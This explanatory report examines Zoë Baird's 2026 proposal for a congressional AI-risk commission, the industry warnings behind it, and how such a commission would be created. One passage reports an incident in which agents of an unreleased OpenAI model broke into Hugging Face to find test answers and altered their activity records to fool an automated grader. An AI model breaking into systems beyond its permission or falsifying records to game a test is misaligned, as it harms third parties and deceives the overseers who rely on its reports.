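# Zoë Baird's call for a congressional commission on AI risk

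## What Baird proposed, and who she is

Zoë Baird is an American lawyer who has worked in government, large companies and philanthropy. On October 23, 2026, she published an essay, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, in Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet that covers technology and democracy. She calls on Congress to set up a temporary commission on the risks of artificial intelligence. The commission would bring together lawmakers, former officials, AI companies and outside experts, and would deliver a first report after six months. She wrote the essay in response to warnings about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

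A congressional commission can hold hearings, study a problem and recommend what to do, but it cannot pass laws or give orders to companies. Baird's proposal is therefore mainly about how Congress should work out its position on AI, and only in small part about what that position should be.

### The argument of the essay

Baird begins by writing that the heads of the main frontier AI developers are warning of potential catastrophe and asking for a slowdown and for regulation. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the United Nations Security Council that badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Baird writes that Congress and the president are far from consensus on the government's role, and that Congress is unprepared. President Donald Trump has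 argued that the country needs no new rules specific to AI. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said at the UN the same week as Amodei's warning, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

Baird argues that twice in recent decades, threats changed so sharply that US government institutions were no longer suited to them, first when the Cold War ended and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Both times, a commission helped build agreement quickly. She thinks AI has brought the country to another such moment.

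Baird bases this on who is raising the alarm. Industries do not usually lobby for their own regulation or announce that their products could cause catastrophic harm. When the people who understand a technology best do both, she argues, the debate about whether government needs to act "should be over". The remaining hard questions are what role the government should play and how it can organize itself for that role while keeping America's lead in AI development.

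Baird treats it as settled that the government should act, and every question she would put to the commission is about how. But a bipartisan commission would probably have to include some people who share Trump's view, and they would want to debate whether the government should act at all.

Near the end, she returns to the two precedents. She writes that some in Congress argued in the 1990s that the CIA had lost its reason to exist, and that a commission responded by proposing to turn the intelligence agencies toward newer dangers such as international terrorism. In 2002, a private task force gave the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the September 11 attacks, what she calls a jump start. She concludes that Congress should begin now so that the newly elected Congress can take up AI regulation by spring.

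### The design of the commission

Her specification is short. The AI Commission would be bipartisan and "public-private", and Congress would establish it and give it six months for an initial report. The word "initial" implies later reports, though she sets no date for a final one. Its members would be:

- the congressional leaders of the committees for technology, commerce and national security;
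- former government officials;
- representatives of the public interest and of the private sector, including AI developers but not only them;
- independent experts in the relevant fields.

Baird does not say how many members the commission would have, who they would be, who would lead it or whether it could compel anyone to testify. The law behind her Cold War precedent, the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 1995* (1994), settled such points in detail. It provided for 17 members. The president chose nine from private life, no more than five of them from one party. Party leaders in the House and Senate chose the other eight, half of them sitting lawmakers and half private citizens.

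The same law limited the number of insiders. At most four of the president's nine appointees could be people who had held senior leadership positions in the intelligence community, whose future the commission was to judge. Baird would include AI developers on a commission that advises on their own duties, because she believes that the people who build AI understand it best, but she proposes no similar limit on their number.

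The AI Commission would take up four questions:

1. What is the federal government's role, and which capabilities does it already have or urgently need to build?
2. What responsibilities do the developers of AI systems and those who deploy them have, and how should the government enforce each?
3. How should developers, government agencies and US allies share information, so that regulators can see risks before they turn into harm?
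4. Which global alliances does the United States most urgently need to establish?

Baird already has a view on several of these questions. She wants Congress to define oversight and audit mechanisms for AI companies, and she wants agreements with China, the other leading developer of AI. She points to a gap in current oversight. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, evaluates AI models for the government, but it belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that builds consensus standards and does not regulate anyone.

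Baird wants the government to start right away on "requiring embedded independent reviewers and government safety review", without waiting for the commission's report. She does not explain either measure. Presumably, embedded reviewers would be outsiders who work inside an AI company and can see how it handles safety, and a government safety review would be an official check on its models.

"Requiring" private companies to act takes legal authority, which a commission lacks and which, by Baird's own description, NIST lacks too. Congress would first have to pass a law, or the executive branch would have to find the power in an existing one. Baird is therefore asking for some binding rules immediately and for advice on binding rules in six months, but she does not explain how a Congress and a president so far from consensus would agree on the first set. She also wants the commission to say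 what emergency action the government can take "in the meantime", although much of that time might pass before its first report.

### Commissions, committees and agencies

American law contains no definition of a congressional commission. The Congressional Research Service, in *Congressional Commissions* (2026), offers a working one. The service, which is the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, uses the term for an independent body of several members that meets five conditions:

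- Congress establishes it.
- It exists only for a time.
- Its role is to advise or to commemorate.
- Members of Congress appoint all or some of its members.
- It reports to Congress.

By this definition, Congress created 174 commissions between 1989 and 2025. Some planned anniversaries and memorials, but the great majority studied a policy problem or investigated an event. A typical commission hires a staff, holds hearings, writes a report and then dissolves. The details Baird gives of her proposal fit the definition, but the commission would no longer meet it if Congress left every appointment to the president.

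The name causes confusion because Washington has many other commissions. Presidents set up their own advisory commissions, which usually report only to the president. Regulatory commissions are different. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, is a permanent agency that can make rules within the limits of the law and take action against companies that break them.

Unlike commissions, committees consist only of lawmakers. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2025) distinguishes three main types. Standing committees are permanent, and the House has 20 and the Senate 16. Each has a jurisdiction, the set of subjects on which it considers bills, recommends them to the full chamber and oversees government agencies. A chamber generally creates a select committee by a separate resolution, often for a new issue that cuts across those jurisdictions. Some select committees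 can consider bills while others only investigate, and a few have become permanent. Joint committees draw members from both chambers. The four that exist today conduct studies or handle administrative tasks and do not consider bills.

Suppose someone proposes requiring every frontier AI company to undergo a third-party audit, in which an independent organization checks its safety practices. A commission could study the idea and recommend it. A standing committee could write it into a bill and send the bill to the full House or Senate. If the bill became law, a regulatory agency could write the detailed rules and penalize a company that refused to comply.

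The recommendations of Baird's AI Commission would not be binding until Congress or the executive branch acted on them. Congress has occasionally given a commission's advice more force than Baird proposes. To close military bases, it passed a law under which a commission's list, once the president had approved it, would take effect unless Congress rejected the whole list.

A commission can consider together subjects that Congress divides among many committees. The Congressional Research Service gives this as one reason to create one, and Baird's wish to include committee leaders from technology, commerce and national security suggests how widely AI is spread across committees. The service also reports a long-standing complaint that lawmakers can use a commission to take credit for addressing a controversial topic without taking a position on it.

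### Baird's career and her part in the precedents

Baird was associate counsel to President Jimmy Carter in 1980 and 1981 and later became general counsel of the insurance company Aetna. Most Americans first heard of her in the winter of 1992–93. On December 24, 1992, President-elect Bill Clinton chose her to be attorney general, the first woman picked for that office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Wraps Up His Diverse High Command* (1992).

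The nomination lasted four weeks. Baird had hired a Peruvian couple for her household knowing they could not legally work in the United States, and she and her husband had not paid Social Security taxes on the couple's wages. The White House announced her withdrawal early on January 22, 1993, after a day in which 11 senators from both parties declared their opposition (Los Angeles Times, *Under Fire, Baird Withdraws Bid for Attorney General*, 1993). In his *Letter on Withdrawal of the Nomination of Zoe Baird*, Clinton (1993) told her he hoped she would take on other assignments in his administration.

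Baird has served on the kind of mixed panel she now recommends. On February 2, 1995, Clinton (1995), in his *Statement on Appointments to the Commission on the Roles and Capabilities*, named her to a panel that was to review the work of the US intelligence agencies. The panel, usually called the Aspin–Brown Commission after its successive chairs, Les Aspin and Harold Brown, is the Cold War precedent in her essay. Baird, who was still at Aetna, took one of the seats for people from private life. She served alongside sitting lawmakers, including James Exon of Nebraska, one of the senators who had opposed her confirmation.

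Her next and longest post was at the Markle Foundation, a private philanthropy concerned with information technology and public needs. She joined as president in 1998 and left in October 2022, according to the foundation's biography *Zoë Baird*. Markle convened the national security task force that she describes as a forerunner of the 9/11 Commission, on which she did not serve. She dates the task force's start to April 2002, but the Brookings Institution's *New Task Force Aims to Protect Nation With Better Information and Technology* (2002) announced it on March 6, with Baird and James Barksdale, the former head of the software company Netscape, as co-chairs.

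She went from Markle to the Commerce Department as senior counselor to Gina Raimondo, President Joe Biden's commerce secretary. The department announced that she would work on job training and on American competitiveness in key technologies. The Center for American Progress Action Fund's biography *Zoë Baird* adds that she led the administration's international work on AI. She is now a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank in Washington. The center's announcement of her appointment, *CAP Welcomes Zoë Baird as a Senior Fellow*, lists her fields as the workforce, scientific research in higher education, and democracy, but not AI.

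Readers of the essay learn only some of this. When Baird introduces the Markle task force, she mentions that she used to be the foundation's chief executive, and the author note below the essay includes this too, but she doesn't mention that she co-chaired the task force. Neither the essay nor the note states that she sat on the Aspin–Brown Commission, which she calls only "a Congressional Commission", with a link to an encyclopedia entry about it. Her biography at the Center for American Progress Action Fund does list her membership. She knows from experience how such panels reach agreement, which is a reason to take her advice on them seriously. But when she praises what the two panels achieved, she is partly praising her own work, so her account of their success needs support from people who had no part in them.

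## The warnings from AI companies, and what follows from them

The warnings Baird relies on came within about two weeks in September 2026. The people who gave them agreed that frontier AI was dangerous but asked for rather different things. These differences matter because Baird treats the warnings as a single call for a slowdown and regulation, and draws a strong conclusion from it.

### What each person asked for

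Much of the alarm came from an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on ExploitGym, an internal test of how well AI can exploit software flaws. The model ran as a large group of agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents began to communicate through a shared software repository. Together they broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models, apparently to find the test's answers. They then altered their activity records to trick the automated grader, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

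That same month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter about automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems. They asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" this research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. In a series of social media posts, he accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that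 Coxon was correct. Hubinger estimated the risk at more than 10 percent within ten years, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026).

Coxon's posts got the attention of Congress, which the July letter apparently had not. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, said most politicians were hearing from an AI researcher for the first time. Within days, dozens of lawmakers were promoting proposals to regulate AI models.

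On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive published the fullest case for slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, although the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage, he thought that more capable agents with the same faults as the ones involved could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

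Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier AI company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access an employee has. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would run into legal obstacles, so the companies would need help from government.
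3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

He did not ask companies to stop training models. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the risk.

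Three rivals supported Amodei within days, though each endorsed something narrower. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit independent evaluators on the same terms. He wrote that pacing would be worthwhile despite its drawbacks, and that OpenAI would need the government's help "for international coordination", according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work. He connected it to his company's call for an industry-wide standards body, as Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reported.

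Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, posted "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release what they had developed. Musk's later comment leaves out the core of Amodei's plan, which is for companies to improve their models more slowly.

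On September 23, Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face addressed the United Nations Security Council. Baird links to an Axios report on that session when she writes that the developers are "sounding the alarm". Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Altman said governments accountable to the public should help shape the most important decisions about AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

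Responding to the AI companies' warnings, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the council that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global institutions, as Business Standard's *For humanity's sake, please control the AI we created* reported.

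Baird's summary fits Amodei best. He called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to slow the pace, whereas Altman's specific request to Washington that month concerned diplomacy. Anthropic and OpenAI had also published competing plans for federal law by June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, the main difference was whether the government could block a model's release. The official evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not, whereas Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. If AI developers sat on Baird's AI Commission, the other members would hear several industry positions on this central question.

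### Is the danger real?

Baird argues that the danger is real, that the government must act, and that little time remains. She supports all three claims with the observation that industries do not typically ask to be regulated, but this is better evidence for some of the claims than for others.

President Trump made almost the same observation five weeks before Baird but drew the opposite conclusion. On September 14 he asked on social media when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and he declared that talk of AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX", according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that his adviser David Sacks and the co-hosts of Sacks's podcast had already suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the election season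 and to competition from open-source AI. Baird takes the unusual request for regulation as a sign of sincerity, while Trump takes it as a sign of a trick, and the rarity of such requests does not show which of them is right.

They may not be very rare. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Economists now call this regulatory capture. Established companies can use regulation to keep out new competitors, for example. One of Stigler's examples was the US airline industry. The airlines' trade association had lobbied for the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, which gave a federal agency control over fares and over which airlines could fly which routes. Stigler noted that more than 30 years later, the regulators had not allowed any new major airline to start up.

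Several critics expect that AI regulation would also favor established companies. The American Conservative predicted that heavy rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle", because only rich, established developers could afford to comply. In *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, the columnist Aditya Sinha argued that requiring a certificate for every model above a certain capability would freeze the ranking of companies as it stood on the day the law took effect. Anthropic has a high rank to protect. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow, while it prepared to sell shares to the public and boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion.

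Stigler's theory also fits the split within the industry. In August, according to The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company each called Trump to stop a plan for a self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the top three developers. Some AI companies were asking for rules while others lobbied against them, and Musk appeared on both sides within about a month.

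Sinha thinks the theory that Amodei is acting out of self-interest has a weakness, because the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and a company does not usually capture a regulator that is punishing it. That objection would be weak if another agency wrote the rules. What Amodei has asked for since then is better evidence. On November 30 he published an outline for legislation that would let the government block unsafe models. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also opposed broad preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, and any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company acting mainly out of self-interest would more likely ask for one mild federal law and protection from lawsuits. Still, whatever Amodei's motives, testing requirements would cost a small company a larger share of its money than they would cost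 Anthropic.

The companies' earlier conduct also gives some reason not to assume that their support for regulation in general will extend to a particular bill. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Anthropic first opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill and then offered only hedged support.

None of this shows whether the danger is real. Flying was dangerous in 1938, and the law that protected the airlines from competition also dealt with safety. When Congress ended federal control of fares and routes in 1978, it kept the safety rules. The airlines' motives were a good reason to distrust the limits on competition, but they didn't affect whether planes crashed. Likewise, AI companies' motives matter a great deal when judging the details of a law, but much less when judging whether what they describe could happen.

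The Hugging Face break-in is the best evidence that does not depend on the chief executives' sincerity, because it embarrassed OpenAI, and an outside organization, METR, investigated it. Agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack, and their developer failed to contain them. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Warnings also came from people without an AI product to sell. Coxon gave up his job before he spoke. The Korea Times reported that Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who co-chairs an independent scientific panel created by the UN General Assembly, told the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". These warnings weaken the theory that the alarm is a sales technique, but they don't rule it out. Trent wrote on his blog that the timing of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay was suspiciously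 convenient, and he called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department.

If a financial interest disqualifies a witness, Trump's also counts against him. The New Republic reports that his 2026 disclosures show purchases of millions of dollars' worth of shares in companies with AI projects, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet.

There is strong evidence that AI agents can do serious damage their developers did not intend. But the evidence that they could end human life consists largely of expert judgment, and a figure like Hubinger's is a personal estimate that nobody can check against past cases. Congress does not need to settle whether AI agents could end human life before it acts on the risk of unintended damage, although how strict a law should be depends partly on the answer.

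### Must the government act?

Someone can accept the danger and still think the companies should deal with it themselves. Sacks told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down, and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, since they would face huge liability claims if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

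Paul Barrett disagrees with Sacks about regulation but made much the same complaint. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) called the chief executives' warnings a "misdirection play". He argued that the executives draw attention away from what their companies could do alone by demanding national and even global rules, which are very hard to get. Barrett wrote that if Amodei believes companies must improve their models more slowly, he should slow down his own.

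But Barrett also wants Congress to start regulating now, beginning with existing dangers such as cyberattacks and fraud and expanding later. He accepts Baird's conclusion even though he rejects her evidence, so the case for government action can't depend entirely on trusting the people who gave the warnings.

Anthropic has since done some of what Barrett asked. It delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. It also introduced an experimental 14-day waiting period before a newly trained model may help with research on its successor, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported. Barrett might fairly reply that the company could have done this all along. But one company's restraint does not bind the others. If Anthropic's rivals do not also wait, it loses ground and the most capable models come from someone less careful. Musk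 remarked that research was unlikely to slow, which suggests that an endorsement may be worth little.

Outside evaluators have a similar weakness when they are there at a company's invitation. Amodei compares them to the officials whom bank regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Sinha adds that bank examiners work for the supervisor, while an AI company would choose its own evaluators and could keep some power to redact what they publish.

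Sinha also gives what I think is the best reason for government to step in, which Baird doesn't use. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a third party, Hugging Face. Customers can stop buying an unreliable product, but no customer's choice would have protected Hugging Face. Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but only after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. This argument holds whether Amodei is sincere, self-interested or both.

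House Speaker Mike Johnson objected mainly to haste. On September 13 he told CNN that if Congress "just races in" with an emergency session to regulate AI, the United States would lose the race to China. Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike* reports that Johnson also said Congress was "less qualified" to write the rules than the people developing the technology, and that any regulation had to be a partnership with the industry. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Johnson signaled the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past the November election.

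Baird and Johnson both start from the premise that AI companies know more than the government. Baird concludes that government should listen to the companies' warnings and act, while Johnson concludes that the companies should take the lead. His objection applies much more to a hurried law than to a commission. A panel that includes both AI developers and lawmakers and has six months to report is quite close to the partnership he described. Ten other House members, including three Republicans, wanted more than that and wrote to congressional leaders days later that the chamber "could and should immediately take up legislation".

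Trump called the danger a hoax, and in another post on September 14 he wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. If he is right, Congress may have little to add, and Baird needs to answer that argument. About two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord supports steps similar to embedded evaluators. The administration was therefore already doing something about AI safety by the time Baird wrote. The disagreement was over whether companies should face new legal duties, and a warning from the industry, even a sincere one, does not settle that.

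### How short is the time?

Baird writes that there is little time to shape AI, a claim she also takes from the people closest to the technology, but she gives no dates. Amodei's range of 6 to 12 months, counted from his September essay, runs from March to September 2027. That range reflects only his own worry about one kind of attack. More systematic evidence appeared in November, after Baird's essay.

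*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 5, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, which had access to the company's internal data, judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This supports the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down.

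The estimate covers only one company and tasks with clear goals, while much research has vaguer goals. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers, so outsiders cannot fully check the result. Some critics also doubt METR's independence. The American Conservative traces part of METR's funding to a philanthropy whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister, the company's president. But METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which one would not expect from a friendly evaluator.

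Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Its forecasters now all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development a great deal. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50 percent chance of its arrival before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. METR examined the same kind of evidence, so the two findings should not count as fully independent.

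The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer timeline. In a debate on November 27, which Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion (a runaway cycle of AI improving AI) would produce systems better than any human expert. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

These forecasts concern somewhat different events, so we can't compare them directly, but the gap is still more than a decade. Much of the gap depends on how much speeding up AI research would improve AI's capabilities. The Institute for Progress found good empirical support for rapid progress toward automated AI research, but found that people understand much less about how far automation would speed up gains in capabilities and what risks would follow. It still concluded that some government preparation was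 warranted.

I think that is a reasonable way to treat the disagreement. Even Erdil's 20 percent is a high probability for something so disruptive within about two years, and preparing too early is a much smaller mistake than preparing too late. Baird has better support for this claim now than when she wrote.

A short window favors some parts of her proposal more than others. If the AI Futures Project is right, a commission that began work in early 2027 would deliver its first report in the same year that AI could replace the best AI researchers, and Congress would still have to write a law. The reviewers and safety checks that Baird wants immediately would then matter more than the commission. If Erdil's median is closer to the truth, Congress has time to study the question first, and the commission looks like a sensible way to do it.

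## How a commission is created, and whether six months is enough

Congress would have to pass a law to create the AI Commission, and Baird's six months would begin only once the commission existed. The nearest model is the *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026*, a bill that Senators Mark Warner (D-Virginia) and Mike Rounds (R-South Dakota) introduced on March 11. It would set up a congressional commission on how AI is changing the economy. The first report would be due seven months after the bill became law, and the final report after 13 months.

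The bill's subject overlaps little with Baird's. The commission would study jobs, education, the social safety net and tax revenue, along with narrower matters such as electricity for data centers and the safety of self-driving vehicles. Its list of topics does not include AI systems that escape control or the duties of the companies that build them. Lawmakers could copy much of the commission's design, but they would have to change its subject to cover Baird's four questions.

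### From bill to law

A commission bill starts in committee, and most bills go no further. The Senate sent the Warner–Rounds bill to its Commerce Committee. A House version went to five committees on April 16, the last action listed in *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in the legislation tracker LegiScan. The proposal has sponsors from both parties and support from Google, IBM and several think tanks, according to FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking*. Despite that support, the bill may need approval from several committees before it can create a commission meant to work across them.

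Congress could not have passed anything when Baird's essay appeared, because the House was away until after the midterm elections, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* noted. Lawmakers returned on November 9. In *GOP has days to tackle top priorities before Democrats take Congress*, Caprariello counted only 12 session days between November 30 and December 17, a period that also included a government funding deadline. Unfinished bills expire when the outgoing Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors must introduce them again.

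In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join them.

President Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* reported his promise that the government "will not in any way hinder or stifle" the growth of the AI industry. He might accept a commission because it could not hinder any company by itself, but he might also see it as the first step toward regulation he opposes.

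Congress can make a veto less likely by putting the commission into a larger bill that the president wants to sign. It created the 1994 intelligence commission that way, in the yearly law authorizing intelligence activities. The annual defense bill would be the obvious choice for an AI commission. But in November this year's bill was stuck in a dispute over the Iran war, according to NPR's *Congress is coming back to Washington. Here's what to expect* (2026). NPR also thought Democrats were unlikely to compromise on legislation just before they took control.

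### Members, money and staff

After the president signed the Warner–Rounds bill, the four party leaders in Congress would have 45 days to name the commission's ten voting members. The Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader would choose three each, and the two minority leaders two each. Each leader would pick one lawmaker from their own chamber and fill their other places with outside experts, for a total of four lawmakers and six experts. The deputy secretaries of education, labor, commerce and the treasury would be nonvoting members.

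From January, this formula would give Democratic leaders six of the ten appointments. The bill calls for "consensus" recommendations, but a simple majority of the members voting could adopt them. Six Democratic appointees could therefore outvote four Republican ones, though at least one other member would have to attend to meet the usual quorum of seven.

Forty-five days is a fairly short deadline for appointments. Straus (2022), in the Congressional Research Service guide *Designing Congressional Commissions*, found that laws since 1989 had allowed anything from 15 days to 18 months. If seats are still vacant after 45 days, the bill lowers the quorum, apparently so that one slow leader cannot keep the commission from working.

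It would be easier to cause delay over the choice of chairs. The four leaders would have to agree on two co-chairs, one from each party and one from each chamber, and the bill sets no deadline. The commission could do very little without the co-chairs, who hire the staff, call meetings after the first one and sign subpoenas. Most commissions elect their own chair instead, according to Straus.

Waiting for funding can also delay a commission. Many laws that create commissions only authorize funding, which Congress must then provide in a separate spending law. For a commission on manufactured housing, the 60-day period for appointments began only when the money arrived. The Warner–Rounds bill avoids this problem by providing $5.25 million itself. Total spending ranges from several hundred thousand dollars to more than $13 million per commission, according to the Congressional Research Service.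 The 9/11 Commission received more than $10 million and had a full-time staff of about 75.

An AI commission would have particular trouble hiring. The bill saves time by exempting commission staff from the usual civil service hiring rules, but it limits their pay. A consultant could earn at most the daily equivalent of $197,200 a year at 2026 rates, and an employee somewhat less, while leading AI companies pay senior researchers far more. Federal agencies could lend employees, and Baird's commission would presumably want some from CAISI, but the bill does not require any agency to lend them.

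Some of the staff and outside members would also need security clearances, especially to study foreign AI programs or attacks on American networks. Members of Congress have access to classified information by virtue of their office, but private citizens must wait for the executive branch to investigate and approve them. The Warner–Rounds bill requires its commission to protect classified information but sets no deadline for clearances. In creating Baird's commission, Congress could tell agencies to hurry, but the commission would still depend on an administration that might not welcome the inquiry.

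### Hearings, subpoenas and the report

Nearly all commissions can hold hearings and ask government agencies for information, but the laws that let them ask usually provide no way to enforce a request. One remedy is to publicize how well agencies cooperate. For example, Congress required a commission on mental health care for veterans to report every 30 days on the Department of Veterans Affairs' cooperation.

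A subpoena, an order to testify or hand over documents, is much stronger. Straus identified only 12 congressional commissions since 1989 that had this power. Lawmakers have worried that unelected members might misuse it and have often attached conditions. The commission on the 2008 financial crisis could issue a subpoena only if at least one member appointed by the minority party agreed. A commission on gambling could demand documents but not force anyone to testify.

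The Warner–Rounds commission would have full subpoena power, but the bill refers to the signature of "the co-chairs", so either party could probably block a subpoena. Anyone who defied a subpoena could be prosecuted for contempt of Congress, but in practice the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would decide whether to prosecute.

Baird's commission would need subpoena power more than a commission on the job market would, because the latter can rely largely on public statistics. A few companies hold the best evidence about frontier AI, and they can withhold it or keep much of it from the public, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. If the commission relied on voluntary cooperation, it would learn least from companies that had serious problems to hide.

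Members must then agree on a report. Most laws require only a simple majority for this, but some require more. In the late 1990s, a commission on the future of Medicare needed 11 of its 17 members to approve any recommendation, and its main plan won only 10 votes. A high threshold protects the minority and makes the result more credible, but it can also leave a commission with nothing to recommend or push members toward statements so general that nobody objects.

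The Warner–Rounds commission would dissolve 120 days after its final report and could use that time to testify before Congress and publicize its findings. Within 60 days of the report, four cabinet departments would have to send Congress their assessments of it, which would at least force the administration to respond.

### Baird's timetable

Six months from the day Baird published her essay is April 23, 2027. That date fits her wish for a Congress ready to take up regulation "by spring", but a six-month commission could finish by then only if Congress had created it and filled its seats immediately.

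Suppose instead that the president signs a law on January 15, 2027. This is optimistic, since the new Congress would have less than two weeks to introduce the bill and pass it in both chambers. If party leaders take the full 45 days, they finish their appointments on March 1. The date of the first report then depends on when the reporting period starts.

| How the deadline runs | First report due |
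|---|---|
| Six months from Baird's essay | April 23, 2027 |
| Six months from a law signed January 15 | July 15, 2027 |
| Seven months from that law, as in the Warner–Rounds bill | August 15, 2027 |
| Six months from the end of appointments | September 1, 2027 |
| Six months of work after six months of setting up | January 15, 2028 |

The last row uses Straus's estimate that appointing members, recruiting staff and finding offices may take six months or more after a law passes. If Baird's six months ran from the signing of the law, her commission might have to report just as it became ready to start work. Counting from the first meeting would protect its working time, but any delay in appointments would then push back the report. Each month Congress takes to pass the law also delays every date except the first by a month.

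Congress has set short deadlines before. It gave the National Commission on the Cost of Higher Education less than six months for its final report, and the members of a task force on Puerto Rico's economy had to be appointed within 15 days. But the cost of college is a narrower subject than Baird's four questions, which range from the powers of federal agencies to agreements with China. Both official commissions she cites as precedents took more than a year.

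The Warner–Rounds bill would require only a limited first report at seven months, with estimates of how AI will change employment and federal revenue and a list of free resources where the public can learn about AI. Recommendations for new laws can wait until the final report, which would arrive on February 15, 2028, on the January timetable. Baird wants her commission's initial report to help Congress frame regulation, so she is asking for roughly the same work in six months that Warner and Rounds expect after 13.

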